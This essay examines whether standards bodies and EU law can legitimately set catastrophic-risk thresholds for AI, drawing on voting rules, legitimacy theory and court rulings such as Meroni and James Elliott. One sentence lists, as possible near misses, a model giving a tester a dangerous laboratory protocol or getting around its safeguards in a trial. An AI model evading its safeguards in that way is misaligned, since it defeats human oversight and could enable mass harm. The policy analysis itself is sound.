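# Can technical standards bodies legitimately set catastrophic-risk thresholds for AI?

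## How a technical standard can draw a line for dangerous AI

A technical standard is a written specification that many organisations agree to follow. It may set the thickness of a bank card, the fire resistance of a door or the steps a factory takes to control quality. Committees of experts write most standards under the rules of a standards body, and firms mostly follow them by choice. Legislators also rely on standards. A parliament that wants safe lifts usually writes a general duty of safety into law and leaves engineers to specify the cable in a standard.

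Laws on advanced AI often work the same way, and some of them deal with catastrophic risk, meaning the chance that an AI system causes or enables harm on a very large scale, such as mass casualties or loss of human control over the system. Someone has to decide how much of that risk is too much, and it is not obvious that a committee of unelected engineers should do so.

### Measure, test method and level

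A threshold is a line that triggers a duty when a system crosses it. Suppose a law forbids a developer to release an AI model without extra safeguards if the model correctly answers more than 60% of the questions on a test of practical knowledge about biological weapons. The measure is the share of questions answered correctly, the test method is the procedure for finding that share, and the level is 60%.

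Most of the hidden decisions are about the test method. Testers have to choose the questions, whether the model may search the web, how many attempts it gets, and whether to test the public version, which refuses dangerous requests, or a version without the refusals. Suppose a model scores 52% on a single attempt without tools, and 67% with a search engine and ten attempts. If the law sets the threshold between those scores, the model is below it under one method and above it under the other. Whoever writes the method therefore has partial control over the effective threshold.

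Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, point out that a model can give different outputs each time it runs on the same input, so a standard has to define how much variation is acceptable. If scores move by three points between runs, a model that scores 59% may or may not be over the line, and the standard has to specify whether the developer gets the benefit of the doubt.

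Different bodies can decide each part. A parliament could choose biological-weapons knowledge as the measure, a government laboratory could write the test, and a regulator could set the 60% after a public consultation. A parliament could instead require only that risk be "acceptable", leaving a standards committee to choose the measure, the test and the level, or to let the developer set the level. Virologists know more than voters about the empirical question of whether a high score predicts real help to a weapon-maker. But whether 60% is too high also depends on how people weigh a small chance of mass death against the model's benefits, and virologists have no special authority to decide that.

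### Four standards bodies

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are private organisations that work together on AI. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, are also private and set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a federal agency, and TC260 is the cybersecurity standards committee in China's state standards system.

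| Body | Who belongs | Who votes | Who pays | Price of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | National standards bodies | National bodies; one vote per country in joint committees | National bodies, through dues; participants bear travel and time | Buyers pay |
| CEN-CENELEC | National bodies of 34 countries, including the UK and Türkiye | National bodies, with weighted votes on standards | Members, with some EU grants | Buyers pay |
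| NIST | No members; agency staff | Nobody; the agency decides after public comment | US taxpayers | Free |
| TC260 | Ministries, research institutes, companies | Committee members; the state then issues national standards | State-run secretariat; participants lend staff | Drafts free online |

Companies and charities have no vote of their own in the European system. In its guidance *Enquiry/Formal Vote*, CEN expects each national member to collect the views of industry, public authorities and civil society in its country, cast a vote that reflects the balance of those views, and abstain if the groups cannot agree. Individual experts join through their national body. Adam Leon Smith writes in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* that JTC 21 has hundreds of these experts, from 35 countries, and is the largest committee that anyone in the standards community has seen.

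### One standard from request to publication

EN 18286 is the first standard that CEN and CENELEC finished in support of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. It describes a quality management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and records a company uses to keep control of the AI systems it provides.

National members, trade associations and others can propose a European standard, but this one began with a standardisation request, the European Commission's formal order for standards in support of a law. According to a timeline from the Council of the EU, the Commission adopted the request in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act appeared in July 2024, and set a deadline of April 2025. A new request in the second quarter of 2025 moved the deadline to August 2026.

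Under the Internal Regulations of CEN-CENELEC (2026), a project goes ahead only if at least five national members commit to taking part. A working group of JTC 21 wrote the draft, and the Danish standards body ran the committee's secretariat. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, contributed from the start, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. The Europeans could in principle have adopted an existing international standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, but the European Commission explains in its published answers to common questions that the standard's goals and definitions did not match what the AI Act requires.

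Working drafts circulate inside the committee until its chair judges that the members have reached consensus. The text then goes out for 12 weeks of public comment, a stage CEN calls the enquiry, and national members vote at the end. The enquiry for EN 18286 opened on 30 October 2025 (CEN, *prEN 18286*, 2025) and closed on 22 January 2026. The committee must evaluate every comment and decide what to do about it. A final text normally goes to an eight-week formal vote, after which technical changes are possible only in exceptional cases. The formal vote on EN 18286 closed on 11 June 2026 (CEN, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026).

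CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication on 30 July. The German national body, DIN (2026), sells its edition from €149.80. In the final step, the Commission published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, which Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, dates to 14 October 2026.

The process took about three years and five months from the first request to publication in the Official Journal. Some of the delay arose because the law was unfinished when the work began. Even so, work on a pass mark for a biological-weapons test on the same schedule would have begun with the models of early 2023 in mind. CEN and CENELEC require a review of each standard at least every five years, and a committee can start one sooner.

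### Consensus and the count of votes

The ISO/IEC Directives (2026), which govern ISO and IEC technical work, define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". Consensus also requires a process that tries to take account of every party's views and reconcile conflicting arguments, but it does not require unanimity. CEN uses the same wording.

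Under the Directives, the committee's leadership decides case by case which interests count as concerned and whether an objection amounts to sustained opposition. The leadership must hear such an objection and try in good faith to resolve it, but it need not succeed. The objector can appeal but has no veto. If doubt remains about a revised committee draft, a two-thirds majority of the participating members who vote may be enough to send it forward.

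National ballots follow arithmetic instead. At ISO and IEC a draft international standard passes if it meets two conditions:

- at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour;
- no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against.

The same test applies at the 12-week enquiry and the six-week final ballot, and abstentions do not count. If 24 participating members vote, 16 for and 8 against, the draft meets the first condition with two-thirds in favour. It fails the second because a third of the votes are negative and the limit is a quarter. If eight countries that only observe the committee also vote in favour, the negative share falls to 8 of 32, exactly a quarter, and the draft passes.

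ISO and IEC disregard a negative vote that comes without technical comments. If the comments are not clearly technical, the committee's officers raise the matter with the country that cast the vote. This rule is sensible for screw threads but can be a problem for catastrophic risk. A country might accept every technical detail of the biological-weapons test and still think that 60% is more danger than its public should have to bear. It would have to state that objection in technical terms or risk having its vote disregarded.

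CEN approves a standard if at least 55% of the votes cast are in favour and the countries in favour hold at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. CENELEC requires a simple majority of votes and at least 71% of weighted votes. For standards requested by the Commission, votes are counted twice, once across all members and once across members from the European Economic Area (here, the 27 EU states plus Iceland and Norway). CEN and CENELEC introduced this for decisions launched from 10 July 2023, after a change in EU law (CEN-CENELEC, 2023). Under CEN's *Voting policy*, a standard is approved if the European Economic Area members vote yes, even if the full membership votes no. If the European Economic Area members vote no and the full membership votes yes, the technical boards look for agreement. If they find none, the European Economic Area members decide by a weighted vote.

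CEN ran the ballots on EN 18286, so its voting percentages applied. Germany and France together have about a third of the area's population. If every country in the area votes, those two cannot block a text by themselves, but they can with the Netherlands. A risk level in a European standard could therefore bind a country whose delegates opposed it, much as EU legislation can. But the delegates who vote on a standard answer to a national standards body, which in many countries is a private association.

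### What the law decides and what the standard decides

Since 1985, under a policy called the New Approach, the EU has divided rule-making between legislation and technical standards. Legislation states only "essential requirements", and harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request, supply the technical detail. When the Commission cites a harmonised standard in the Official Journal, products that follow it gain a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must treat them as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

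This arrangement depends on legislators having already made the political choice. Under the recitals of the European Union's (2012) standardisation regulation, essential requirements should be precise enough that standards bodies do not misread them. The EU's requirements for AI have little of that precision. Article 9 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risk until what remains "is judged to be acceptable", but it gives no figure.

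The European Commission supervises the result. It listed its powers in a reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission issues the request for a standard, sends observers without a vote (seven of its officials were registered with JTC 21), reviews the finished text and can refuse to cite it. Parliament and the member states can object afterwards. The Commission also accepted that it must monitor the work in detail, a duty it traces to the 2016 *James Elliott* ruling of the EU's Court of Justice. But it said that the technical content is the standards bodies' own business, and that it may not interfere so long as the text follows the required procedure and matches the law. This check is strong where the law contains a number, but weaker where the law contains only the word "acceptable", because a reviewer then has little to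 compare a committee's chosen level with.

### A line that legislators drew themselves

The AI Act also shows the alternative, because Parliament and the member states wrote a number into the law for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Article 51, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer must then notify the Commission. Unless it can show that the model is an exception, it must also test the model, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

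Engineers usually estimate training compute as 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) and *D* is the number of word fragments in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion fragments uses 6 × 10^24, which is below the line, but doubling the parameters raises the total to 1.2 × 10^25, which is above it.

Here the legislature chose both the measure and the level, and it gave the Commission power to amend the threshold later. The Commission set out the test method in its guidance on which computations to count, published in July 2025. None of this requires a standards committee, and anyone can read the threshold for free. The weakness is that compute is a rough proxy for what a model can do, and a rougher one for the harm it might cause. The 10^25 threshold determines which developers have to look for catastrophic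 risks, but not how much risk they may leave in place once they have looked.

As far as public documents show, no standards body had set a catastrophic-risk threshold for AI by early December 2026. No European body had received an order to set one. The Commission's request covers ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, all for high-risk systems such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure. The draft of EN 18286 has headings ranging from quality policy to incident reporting, but none on a maximum level of risk.

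Bisconti and Galisai doubt that a general AI standard could contain such a level. A miss rate that people tolerate in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis, so they would have general standards supply the methods and sector standards set the thresholds. This reasoning fits hospitals and railways well, but it helps less with a general-purpose model that could assist in making a pathogen, because no sector with its own standards committee covers that danger. For now, the EU relies on a voluntary Code of Practice for the largest models, under which each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

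## What would make a standards body's decision legitimate

A committee that set the 60% pass mark for the biological-weapons test would decide which models developers may freely release and how much danger everyone else must live with. Developers and the public could both ask why they should accept its decision. Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, calls a good answer a legitimating argument, one that establishes a moral duty to obey a binding decision even when it conflicts with a person's own preferences.

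Werle and Iversen (2006), in *Promoting Legitimacy in Technical Standardization*, argue that even voluntary standards need democratic legitimacy. Scharpf's own account gives some support to the opposite view, that a standards body doesn't need it because nobody has to follow a standard. He notes that associations govern their members mainly through voluntary compliance, and fall back on the state's laws when that fails. But Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, describe the EU's harmonised standards as voluntary in theory and close to obligatory in practice, because a company that ignores one has to prove by other means that it complies with the law.

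The objection also does not apply to most of the people a catastrophe would affect. A developer may be able to choose whether to follow the standard, but that choice is not open to people who could die in a pandemic that a model helped to start.

### Input, output and throughput

Scharpf derives two tests from Abraham Lincoln's description of democracy as government by the people and for the people. The input test, based on "by the people", requires binding decisions to come from the real preferences of those they bind. Elections are the usual way to achieve this, but Scharpf also rates consensus highly, on the old legal principle that people who have consented cannot complain of an injury. However, he thinks the search for consensus can block every effective solution.

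To pass the input test, a standards body would have to show that the people exposed to the risk, or representatives who answer to them, agreed to the threshold. Agreement within the committee is not enough by itself, because a consensus among 20 developers shows only that those developers consented.

To pass the output test ("for the people"), decisions should solve problems that individuals and markets cannot solve alone, and they should serve the common interest. Scharpf includes a safeguard to stop office holders from using their power for themselves and their clients. A standards body would therefore have to show that its threshold prevents serious harm at a reasonable cost, and that the companies on the committee did not tilt it in their own favour. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Schmidt (2013) adds that results must fit citizens' values, so a policy that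 works as intended can still fail the output test if the public rejects its aims.

Schmidt added a third test, throughput, which concerns what happens between the public's demands and the final decision. It covers whether the procedure works, is transparent, holds decision-makers accountable and gives outside groups balanced access. Schmidt and Wood (2019) write in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* that accountability involves giving information, discussing it in a forum and facing possible sanctions. To pass this test, a standards body would have to publish its drafts and reasons, disclose who employs the drafters, let groups other than industry take part in earnest, and answer to someone who could penalise or reverse it. Kanevskaia (2023), in *Legitimacy of ICT Standardization*, considers Schmidt's three tests the most relevant framework for standards in information and communication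 technology.

Schmidt argues that improving an institution's procedures does little for public acceptance, while corruption, bias or exclusion can discredit everything else the institution does. One of her examples is Watergate, where Richard Nixon's cover-up cast doubt on unrelated achievements, such as his environmental policy. A committee chair's undisclosed stake in an AI company could similarly discredit a sensible threshold.

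### Expertise and reach without a mandate

The political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli studied ISO, IEC and the International Accounting Standards Board, a private body that writes rules for company accounts. They surveyed more than 2,000 firms and conducted over 200 interviews. In The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), they argue that governments hand so much rule-making to such bodies because common rules make trade easier and government regulators often lack the expertise and staff for complex and urgent problems. The argument applies with some force to AI, since many of the people who know how to test advanced models work for the companies that build them.

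I find no stronger argument for these bodies than their reach across borders.

A pandemic can spread beyond the country whose voters approved the threshold. Scharpf describes a similar problem in economic policy, where interest rates that were legitimate in Germany could raise unemployment in France, whose citizens had no vote on them. A threshold set in Washington or Brussels would have the same problem, and one set by an ISO/IEC committee with members from many countries would have less of it. Companies might also follow the committee's threshold more readily. According to Büthe and Mattli, ISO and IEC produce 85% of international standards for manufactured goods, so firms already know the system, and a company that helped write a rule has less reason to fight it.

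The argument that standards bodies move faster than legislatures is weaker. The AI Act took about three years and three months to go from the European Commission's draft in April 2021 to the final law's publication in July 2024. The standard EN 18286 took two months longer to go from request to citation.

However, nobody elected the committee. Büthe and Mattli found that private rule-making is highly political, even though participants argue in technical language. Success depends on how early a country's interest groups learn about new work and whether they agree on a position. Europeans are well organised for this in product standards and Americans in finance, and each side tends to win in its own field. Organisation has little to do with how many people a decision puts at risk. A country with no AI industry and no experts to send is as exposed to an engineered pandemic as any other, but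 it will have little influence on the threshold.

Resources are unequal within countries too. Experts interviewed for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), a British discussion paper, named the time commitment, opaque procedures and industry dominance as barriers to civil society participation. EU law lets organisations that represent groups such as consumers and small businesses propose work and comment on drafts, but as KAN's *Annex III organizations* explains, they have no right to vote.

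A subtler objection is that committees can make value choices without anyone noticing. Gornet and Maxwell give an example from facial recognition, where a test can score fairness by the average error rate across groups or by the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups. Choosing between these measures is a value choice, because mathematics does not determine which is right. Suppose one system has error rates of 1%, 1%, 1% and 9% for four groups, and another has 3% for each. Both average 3%, so they score the same on the first measure, but the gap is eight percentage points for the first system and zero for the second.

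Measures of catastrophic risk have the same problem. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a million deaths has the same expected toll as a certainty of 100 deaths a year. A committee that measures risk by expected deaths has decided that the two are equally bad, and many people would disagree. *The Politics of International Standardization*, a dissertation on how standards bodies work, groups them with courts and central banks as institutions that people have seen as standing behind a veil of expertise.

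Central banks are a useful comparison because many democracies let unelected experts set interest rates. Schmidt argues that citizens accept independent bodies at national level because elected politicians created them and can change both the bodies and their decisions. She argues that the EU largely lacks this control because its rules make such decisions almost impossible to reverse. On this view, a committee could have real authority over a threshold if legislators had a practical way to overrule it. A right to object would add little legitimacy if legislators lacked the votes or the technical staff to use it.

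### Results that nobody can observe

Schmidt and Wood note that scholars often assume good results can make up for weak representation. Few people know who writes the standards for lifts, and few care, because lifts rarely fall. A country with a million lifts and a yearly failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would have about 1,000 failures a year, so people would soon notice a bad standard. Inflation figures provide a similar check on central banks.

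Catastrophic risk has no comparable record. Suppose the public would tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe each year, but a committee's threshold actually allows a 1 in 1,000 chance. The probability of getting through ten years without a catastrophe is about 99.0% under the committee's threshold and 99.9% under the one the public wanted. A decade without a catastrophe is therefore almost no evidence about which threshold is in force. If the risk stayed constant, it would take roughly 3,000 years without a catastrophe to establish with 95% confidence that the yearly chance was below 1 in 1,000.

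Defenders of expert bodies can reply that engineers do not have to wait for disasters. Aviation authorities learn from near collisions. An AI standards body could likewise count near misses, such as a model giving a tester a dangerous laboratory protocol or getting around its safeguards in a trial. In the meantime, a careful expert process could substitute for a record of results. Schmidt and Wood come close to supporting this when they call throughput indispensable where policy results are indeterminate, particularly in the short term.

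A run of serious near misses is good evidence that a threshold is too lax. But to conclude that a threshold is strict enough, a committee also has to know how often near misses turn into catastrophes. With 20 near misses a year, there would be a catastrophe about every five years if 1 in 100 turned into one, and about every 5,000 years if 1 in 100,000 did. There have been enough plane crashes to estimate this rate for aviation. For AI catastrophes, the estimate has to come from models and expert judgment, which the near misses were supposed to check.

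Schmidt and Wood themselves acknowledge that expert procedure, however good, cannot replace public participation or good results. They also report the argument of a critic, Jens Steffek, who doubts that adjusting procedures can address people's deeper grievances about European government. If a committee estimates that a model would double an amateur's chance of making a pathogen, careful procedure gives the public a reason to believe the estimate, but not a reason to think the added risk is acceptable.

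Parliaments are no better able than standards bodies to prove that their thresholds work, and they may be worse at choosing them, since voters seldom reward politicians for preventing a disaster. But a parliament's authority does not rest on results alone, because voters can remove its members. Standards bodies without voters usually cite their record instead, but they have no record of setting thresholds for catastrophic AI risk. The possibility that parliaments would choose worse thresholds is a good reason to have experts advise on them, but not to let experts set them.

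### Can a standard settle a value judgment?

Most academic debate about AI standards concerns fundamental rights, such as protection from discrimination, rather than catastrophic risk. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius framed this debate in 2021. According to Gornet and Maxwell, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that the real rule-making under the AI Act would take place in standardisation, but that the standards bodies lack the expertise to assess fundamental rights.

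Gornet and Maxwell would let standards committees define fairness in several ways, specify how to measure each version and describe how a company should manage risk. Committees should not decide which definition applies to a given use, how much unfairness is tolerable or how much accuracy to give up for fairness. They argue that whether a right has been violated depends on context and must be decided by a judge. A numerical limit would permit a certain amount of discrimination, and companies could stop improving their systems once they were "fair enough".

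This reasoning applies only partly to catastrophic risk. A judge can order a remedy for someone whom a biased system rejected for a job, but no court can undo a pandemic, so somebody has to set the limit in advance. Gornet and Maxwell accept that product-safety standards often contain thresholds, such as a level of fire resistance, but they consider thresholds nearly impossible to set for AI currently because its behaviour varies so much with the situation. Yet they also write, following earlier work by Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino, that a standard can never specify which risks are acceptable.

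The two claims are easier to reconcile if one body defines the levels and another decides which to require. A standard can define doors that resist fire for 30 or 60 minutes, while building regulations specify which buildings need which door. Engineers writing an AI standard could likewise define several grades of safeguard in usable numbers, leaving legislators to decide how much danger is acceptable and which grade to require.

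Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a different remedy in 2024, which they call "ethical disclosure by default". As Gornet and Maxwell describe it, committees would not seek consensus on hard moral questions. Standards would instead specify what developers must report, so that regulators, judges and users could decide whether a system is acceptable. The proposal suits a hospital comparing two diagnostic systems, because it can refuse to buy either. It does less for bystanders, who cannot opt out of a catastrophe such as a pandemic. For catastrophic risk, a regulator would need to read the disclosed figures before release, have the power to stop the model, and have a threshold to compare the figures with.

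The Ada Lovelace Institute concentrated on who takes part. Its researchers suggested that the EU fund more kinds of organisation, give more grants to individual experts from civil society, and create a central hub to support them. They interviewed only a few people and described their findings as inconclusive. They also doubted that wider participation would be enough, because adding people to a committee would probably not supply the political and legal guidance that the AI Act leaves out. Owen Parker, another critic whom Schmidt and Wood discuss, argues that a process that depends on consensus always excludes somebody. Werle and Iversen had already observed standards bodies taking the easier route of considering a wider range of values without directly involving the growing number of people who held them.

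For these reasons the Ada Lovelace Institute also proposed changes outside the committees. The Commission could write common specifications, which are technical requirements it adopts itself when suitable harmonised standards are missing. A new benchmarking institute could take up the questions that JTC 21 avoids or answers badly. But Gornet and Maxwell cite research that found the Commission lacks the staff and technical means even to examine standards comprehensively, and writing them is harder. It would probably have to borrow many of the committees' experts. Unlike a JTC 21 working group, however, the Commission answers to the European Parliament and national governments for what it adopts.

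### The tests applied to one threshold

The biological-weapons test makes it possible to apply the three tests to each part of a threshold separately.

Choosing the measure involves a political decision and a scientific one. The political decision is whether help with biological weapons matters enough to regulate, perhaps ahead of cyberattacks or loss of control. Under the input test, elected legislators should make that decision. The scientific decision is whether the score indicates that danger, and a committee can produce evidence for the output test without waiting for an attack. For example, it could compare how well novices plan harmless laboratory work when helped by a model that scores 40% and by one that scores 70%. If they do equally well with both, the score is a poor measure. To satisfy the throughput test, the committee would publish that evidence and its reasons for rejecting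 other measures.

A standards body has its best claim to legitimacy when it sets the test method. Two laboratories can apply the same method to the same model and see within weeks whether they get the same score. Throughput legitimacy is harder to achieve, because publishing the questions would spread dangerous knowledge and let developers train their models on the answers. The committee would need independent reviewers with access to the sealed questions, and a public account of how it chose them. Input legitimacy matters less, but a committee that controls the method can change whether a model crosses the threshold without changing the 60% figure. Legislators should therefore set the threshold after they have seen the method, and review it whenever the method changes.

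A committee has the weakest claim to decide the level. Its national delegates may have no mandate from the people at risk, and ISO/IEC rules discourage objections that are not technical. The committee also cannot point to results, for the reasons given above. It can explain its choice openly and hear every objection, but that satisfies only the throughput test.

A parliament could decide how much risk is acceptable without having to understand test scores. It might declare that it will tolerate at most a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills more than 10,000 people, and ask the standards committee which score corresponds to that limit. Some experts might answer 60% and others 45%. Choosing 60% could expose the public to more risk than parliament accepted, while choosing 45% could restrict developers more than necessary. Parliament could also settle this choice in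 advance, for instance by requiring the lower figure whenever the experts disagree. Gehring and Kerler (2008) similarly concluded that European standardisation in general is legitimate only when it combines political and technical deliberation.

How much this counts against existing bodies depends on facts that political theory cannot supply. The input objection would be much weaker if consumer groups and countries without an AI industry had often changed the content of standards. A power to overrule a committee means little if politicians have never used it. Theory also doesn't settle how to weigh the tests against each other, so two people who agree on every fact about a committee could still disagree about whether its expertise makes up for its members being unelected.

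## Court rulings on rule-making by private bodies

Courts have ruled on whether a legislature may leave such a choice to a private committee, but on other subjects. The main European cases concern scrap metal, share trading and crushed stone, and the American ones concern coal, trains and telephone charges. None of these cases involves a risk of mass death, but in most of them a private body helped set a number that other people had to accept.

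### Meroni and the levy on scrap metal

In the 1950s six countries ran a common market called the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU. Its steelmakers were short of scrap metal, and imported scrap cost more than local scrap. The Community's executive, the High Authority, made every firm that used scrap share the extra cost of imports. If, for example, imported scrap cost 60 a tonne, local scrap cost 40, and a quarter of all scrap was imported, bringing imports down to the local price would cost 20 per imported tonne, or 5 per tonne of all scrap used.

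Two private agencies in Brussels calculated what each firm owed. When two sister companies in Italy, both called Meroni, failed to pay on time, the High Authority issued enforceable orders against them in October 1956. The companies asked the Community's court to annul the orders, partly because nobody had explained how the agencies calculated the sums. Patrin (2021), in *The Court of Justice in the Archives Project*, reports from the case files that the High Authority argued it did not have to give full reasons, because it had delegated the task.

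*Meroni Behind the Scenes* (Patrin, 2021) explains that large steel companies mostly ran the agencies. The Meroni firms complained that the levy would ruin smaller competitors. A great deal of money depended on who set the rate, even though setting it looked like arithmetic.

The court annulled the orders in 1958. It held that the High Authority would have had to state reasons and publish its data if it had set the levy itself, and could not escape those duties by giving the job to someone else. It then went further than the companies had asked and considered which powers an outside body could hold at all. It allowed delegation to private bodies on these conditions, now known as the Meroni doctrine:

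- the delegated powers are executive and clearly defined;
- the delegating authority sets objective criteria, so that a court can strictly review how the body uses its powers;
- the body does not receive wide discretion to make policy.

The court reasoned that giving a body wide discretion replaces the delegator's choices with the body's own, which brings about "an actual transfer of responsibility". The treaty had divided power among the Community's institutions partly to protect the firms it governed, and those firms would lose that protection if an institution could pass its discretion to outsiders.

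Karl Roemer, the Advocate General (a court officer who gives an independent opinion before the judges rule), would have allowed delegation more readily than the court did, provided that a law specified its content and the affected firms kept full legal protection. Under his approach, an AI standards committee might be able to set a level of tolerable risk if it gave its reasons and a court could review them. The court's approach would not allow this if the committee was making policy, even if its reasons were good.

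### More room for EU agencies

For decades many lawyers read *Meroni* as a ban on giving any discretion to outside bodies, even as the EU created agencies for medicines, chemicals and aviation. The United Kingdom tested this reading when it challenged a 2012 EU regulation that let the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) restrict short selling, in which traders sell shares they do not own, hoping the price will fall. The UK argued that this gave ESMA wide political discretion.

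The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the United Kingdom's challenge in January 2014. A press release on the court's *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014) lists the limits on ESMA's powers that persuaded the judges. ESMA could act only against a cross-border threat to financial markets or stability, and only if national authorities had failed to deal with it. It had to consult the European Systemic Risk Board, notify the national authorities and review each measure at least every three months. The Commission could also specify what counted as a threat.

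ESMA still had to use judgment, for example in deciding whether a measure would do the markets more harm than good. Repasi (2014), in *Assessment of the Judgment of the European Court of Justice*, concludes that an outside body may now hold discretionary powers if the EU legislature created it and the law limits its discretion with conditions and criteria. *The legal limits to 'agencification' in the EU* (European Law Blog, 2014) adds, as a reason for the change, that the EU treaties now expressly let the Court review what agencies do, which removes part of the old worry about uncontrolled power.

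CEN and CENELEC are private bodies, so they do not meet the first condition. In the 2014 ruling, the judges distinguished ESMA, which the EU legislature created, from the private agencies in *Meroni*, so the ruling gives a private committee little help. Patrin thinks it did not entirely settle how far the doctrine reaches, even for agencies. Some scholars Patrin cites would read the doctrine as forbidding only the delegation of basic choices, but deciding how many deaths to risk would probably count as one.

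### James Elliott and the cracked youth centre

The Court of Justice of the European Union's 2016 ruling in *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* arose from a dispute over a youth centre in Ballymun, Dublin. James Elliott Construction built the centre's floors on 225 mm of crushed stone from Irish Asphalt. Cracks later appeared in the floors and ceilings and made the building unusable. The builder spent €1.5 million on repairs and then sued Irish Asphalt.

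In 2011 the Irish High Court blamed pyrite, a mineral that contains sulphur. Tests showed that stone from the building did not meet the Irish version of a European standard, EN 13242, particularly in its sulphur content. The court held that Irish Asphalt had broken its duty under Irish sales law to supply goods of "merchantable quality".

Ireland's Supreme Court rejected the supplier's appeal on the points of Irish law but sent several questions about EU law to the Court of Justice. The Irish court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret a standard written by a private body and, if so, whether EN 13242 allowed proof only by its own test methods, carried out when the supplier delivered the stone. It also asked whether an Irish court had to presume that stone made to the standard was merchantable.

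On the first question, the Court decided that it could interpret the standard. It had already held that it could interpret measures from outside the EU's institutions if they implemented EU law, even if they were not binding. EN 13242 had legal effects because the Commission had published its reference in the Official Journal. After that, stone that met the standard was presumed to comply with the EU's construction products directive and could move freely through the single market. Because people had to consult the standard to find out whether a product had this advantage, the Court held that the standard "forms part of EU law".

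The Court also relied on the Commission's control over the drafting. CEN wrote EN 13242 under a formal order, Mandate M 125, which listed the families of products to cover and the characteristics to measure. CEN had to get its work programme approved, report on its progress, ask before adding anything and submit its final drafts for checking. The Court therefore described the standard as a necessary measure for implementing the directive, one that the Commission "initiated, managed and monitored".

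The other answers limited the standard's reach and did not help Irish Asphalt. The directive aimed to remove barriers to trade, so it did not govern how a buyer proves a breach of contract. The Irish court could accept later tests by other methods, and it did not have to presume that the stone was merchantable.

The Court did not decide two questions because its other answers made that unnecessary. One concerned the CE marking, which shows that a product meets EU rules. The other was whether EN 13242 set a sulphur limit that stone had to meet before the presumption could apply. The Court's best-known ruling on standards therefore leaves open how it would treat a committee's numerical limit.

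### What "part of EU law" means

The phrase alarmed people in standardisation. Van Cleynenbreugel and Demoulin (2017) recall in *The EP's 'European Standards' Resolution in the wake of James Elliott Construction* that only three years earlier, lawyers had thought it obvious that technical standards were voluntary. In July 2017 the European Parliament called for more control over the system.

National courts can ask the Court of Justice what a cited standard means, and its answer applies throughout the EU. Governments also have to respect the standard's effects. The Court has found that Germany broke EU law by imposing extra requirements on construction products that cited standards already covered.

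But the ruling left standards voluntary. A manufacturer could still prove by other means that its product met the directive. The Court also did not say that a standard binds people as a regulation does, or that standards bodies are public authorities. The *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* reads the phrase as concerning only the Court's power to answer questions from national courts. That reading became harder to defend in 2024, when the Court relied on the legal status of cited standards in *Public.Resource.Org v Commission*, a case about public access.

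The European Commission considers that a standard becomes part of EU law only when its reference appears in the Official Journal. On this view, a committee could spend three years negotiating a risk level, and the text would have no legal effect until then.

### Delegated power or voluntary advice?

*James Elliott* created a dilemma for defenders of the European system. If cited standards are law, a private body seems to hold delegated power, and *Meroni* should apply. If they are voluntary, no power has been delegated, but it is hard to explain why they have legal effects or why the Court of Justice interprets them. The Irish court did not ask whether the delegation was lawful, and the Court of Justice did not discuss *Meroni*.

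The argument that standards are voluntary has some legal support. The construction products directive described them as non-mandatory texts from private bodies. CEN cannot fine a company or ban its product, and a text it publishes has no effect under EU law until the Commission, a public authority, decides to cite it.

Companies do, however, face practical pressure to comply. Goodman (2023), in *Thinking Outside the Technical Standardisation Box*, calls compliance with harmonised standards the easiest and safest way to meet EU product rules. Suppose a developer could follow a cited standard for €200,000, or spend €2 million on its own evidence and risk a regulator rejecting it. Few companies would choose the second route, though it would be legal. An older EU directive took account of this kind of pressure. It required governments to notify technical rules that were compulsory in law or in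 practice, and it treated a national law as compulsory in practice if the law gave a presumption of conformity to those who followed a specification. Goodman concludes that delegating regulatory authority to standards bodies inevitably raises constitutional problems.

A government's freedom to demand stricter limits matters more for catastrophic risk than a company's freedom to depart from the standard, though both sides concentrate on the company's freedom. If a cited standard allowed models that scored up to 60% on the biological-weapons test, a developer could voluntarily stop at 40%. But under the reasoning in *James Elliott*, a country that considered 60% reckless could not simply make 40% a further condition of sale. The AI Act allows authorities to act against a compliant system that still presents a risk, but they would have to make the case separately for each system. For the public,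 a cited threshold would therefore work much like law, because it would limit the protection their government could require in advance.

### The Commission's controls

If citing a standard involves delegation, whether the arrangement is acceptable depends on how well the Commission controls the standards bodies. Its powers begin when it first orders a standard and continue for years after the standard is published.

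| Control | What the Commission can do | Use against a badly chosen risk level |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Order a standard and specify what it must cover | Can state the level, or criteria for it, in advance if the law supplies them |
| Monitoring | Attend meetings, comment on drafts and read a progress report every six months | Can warn the committee, but cannot vote or draft |
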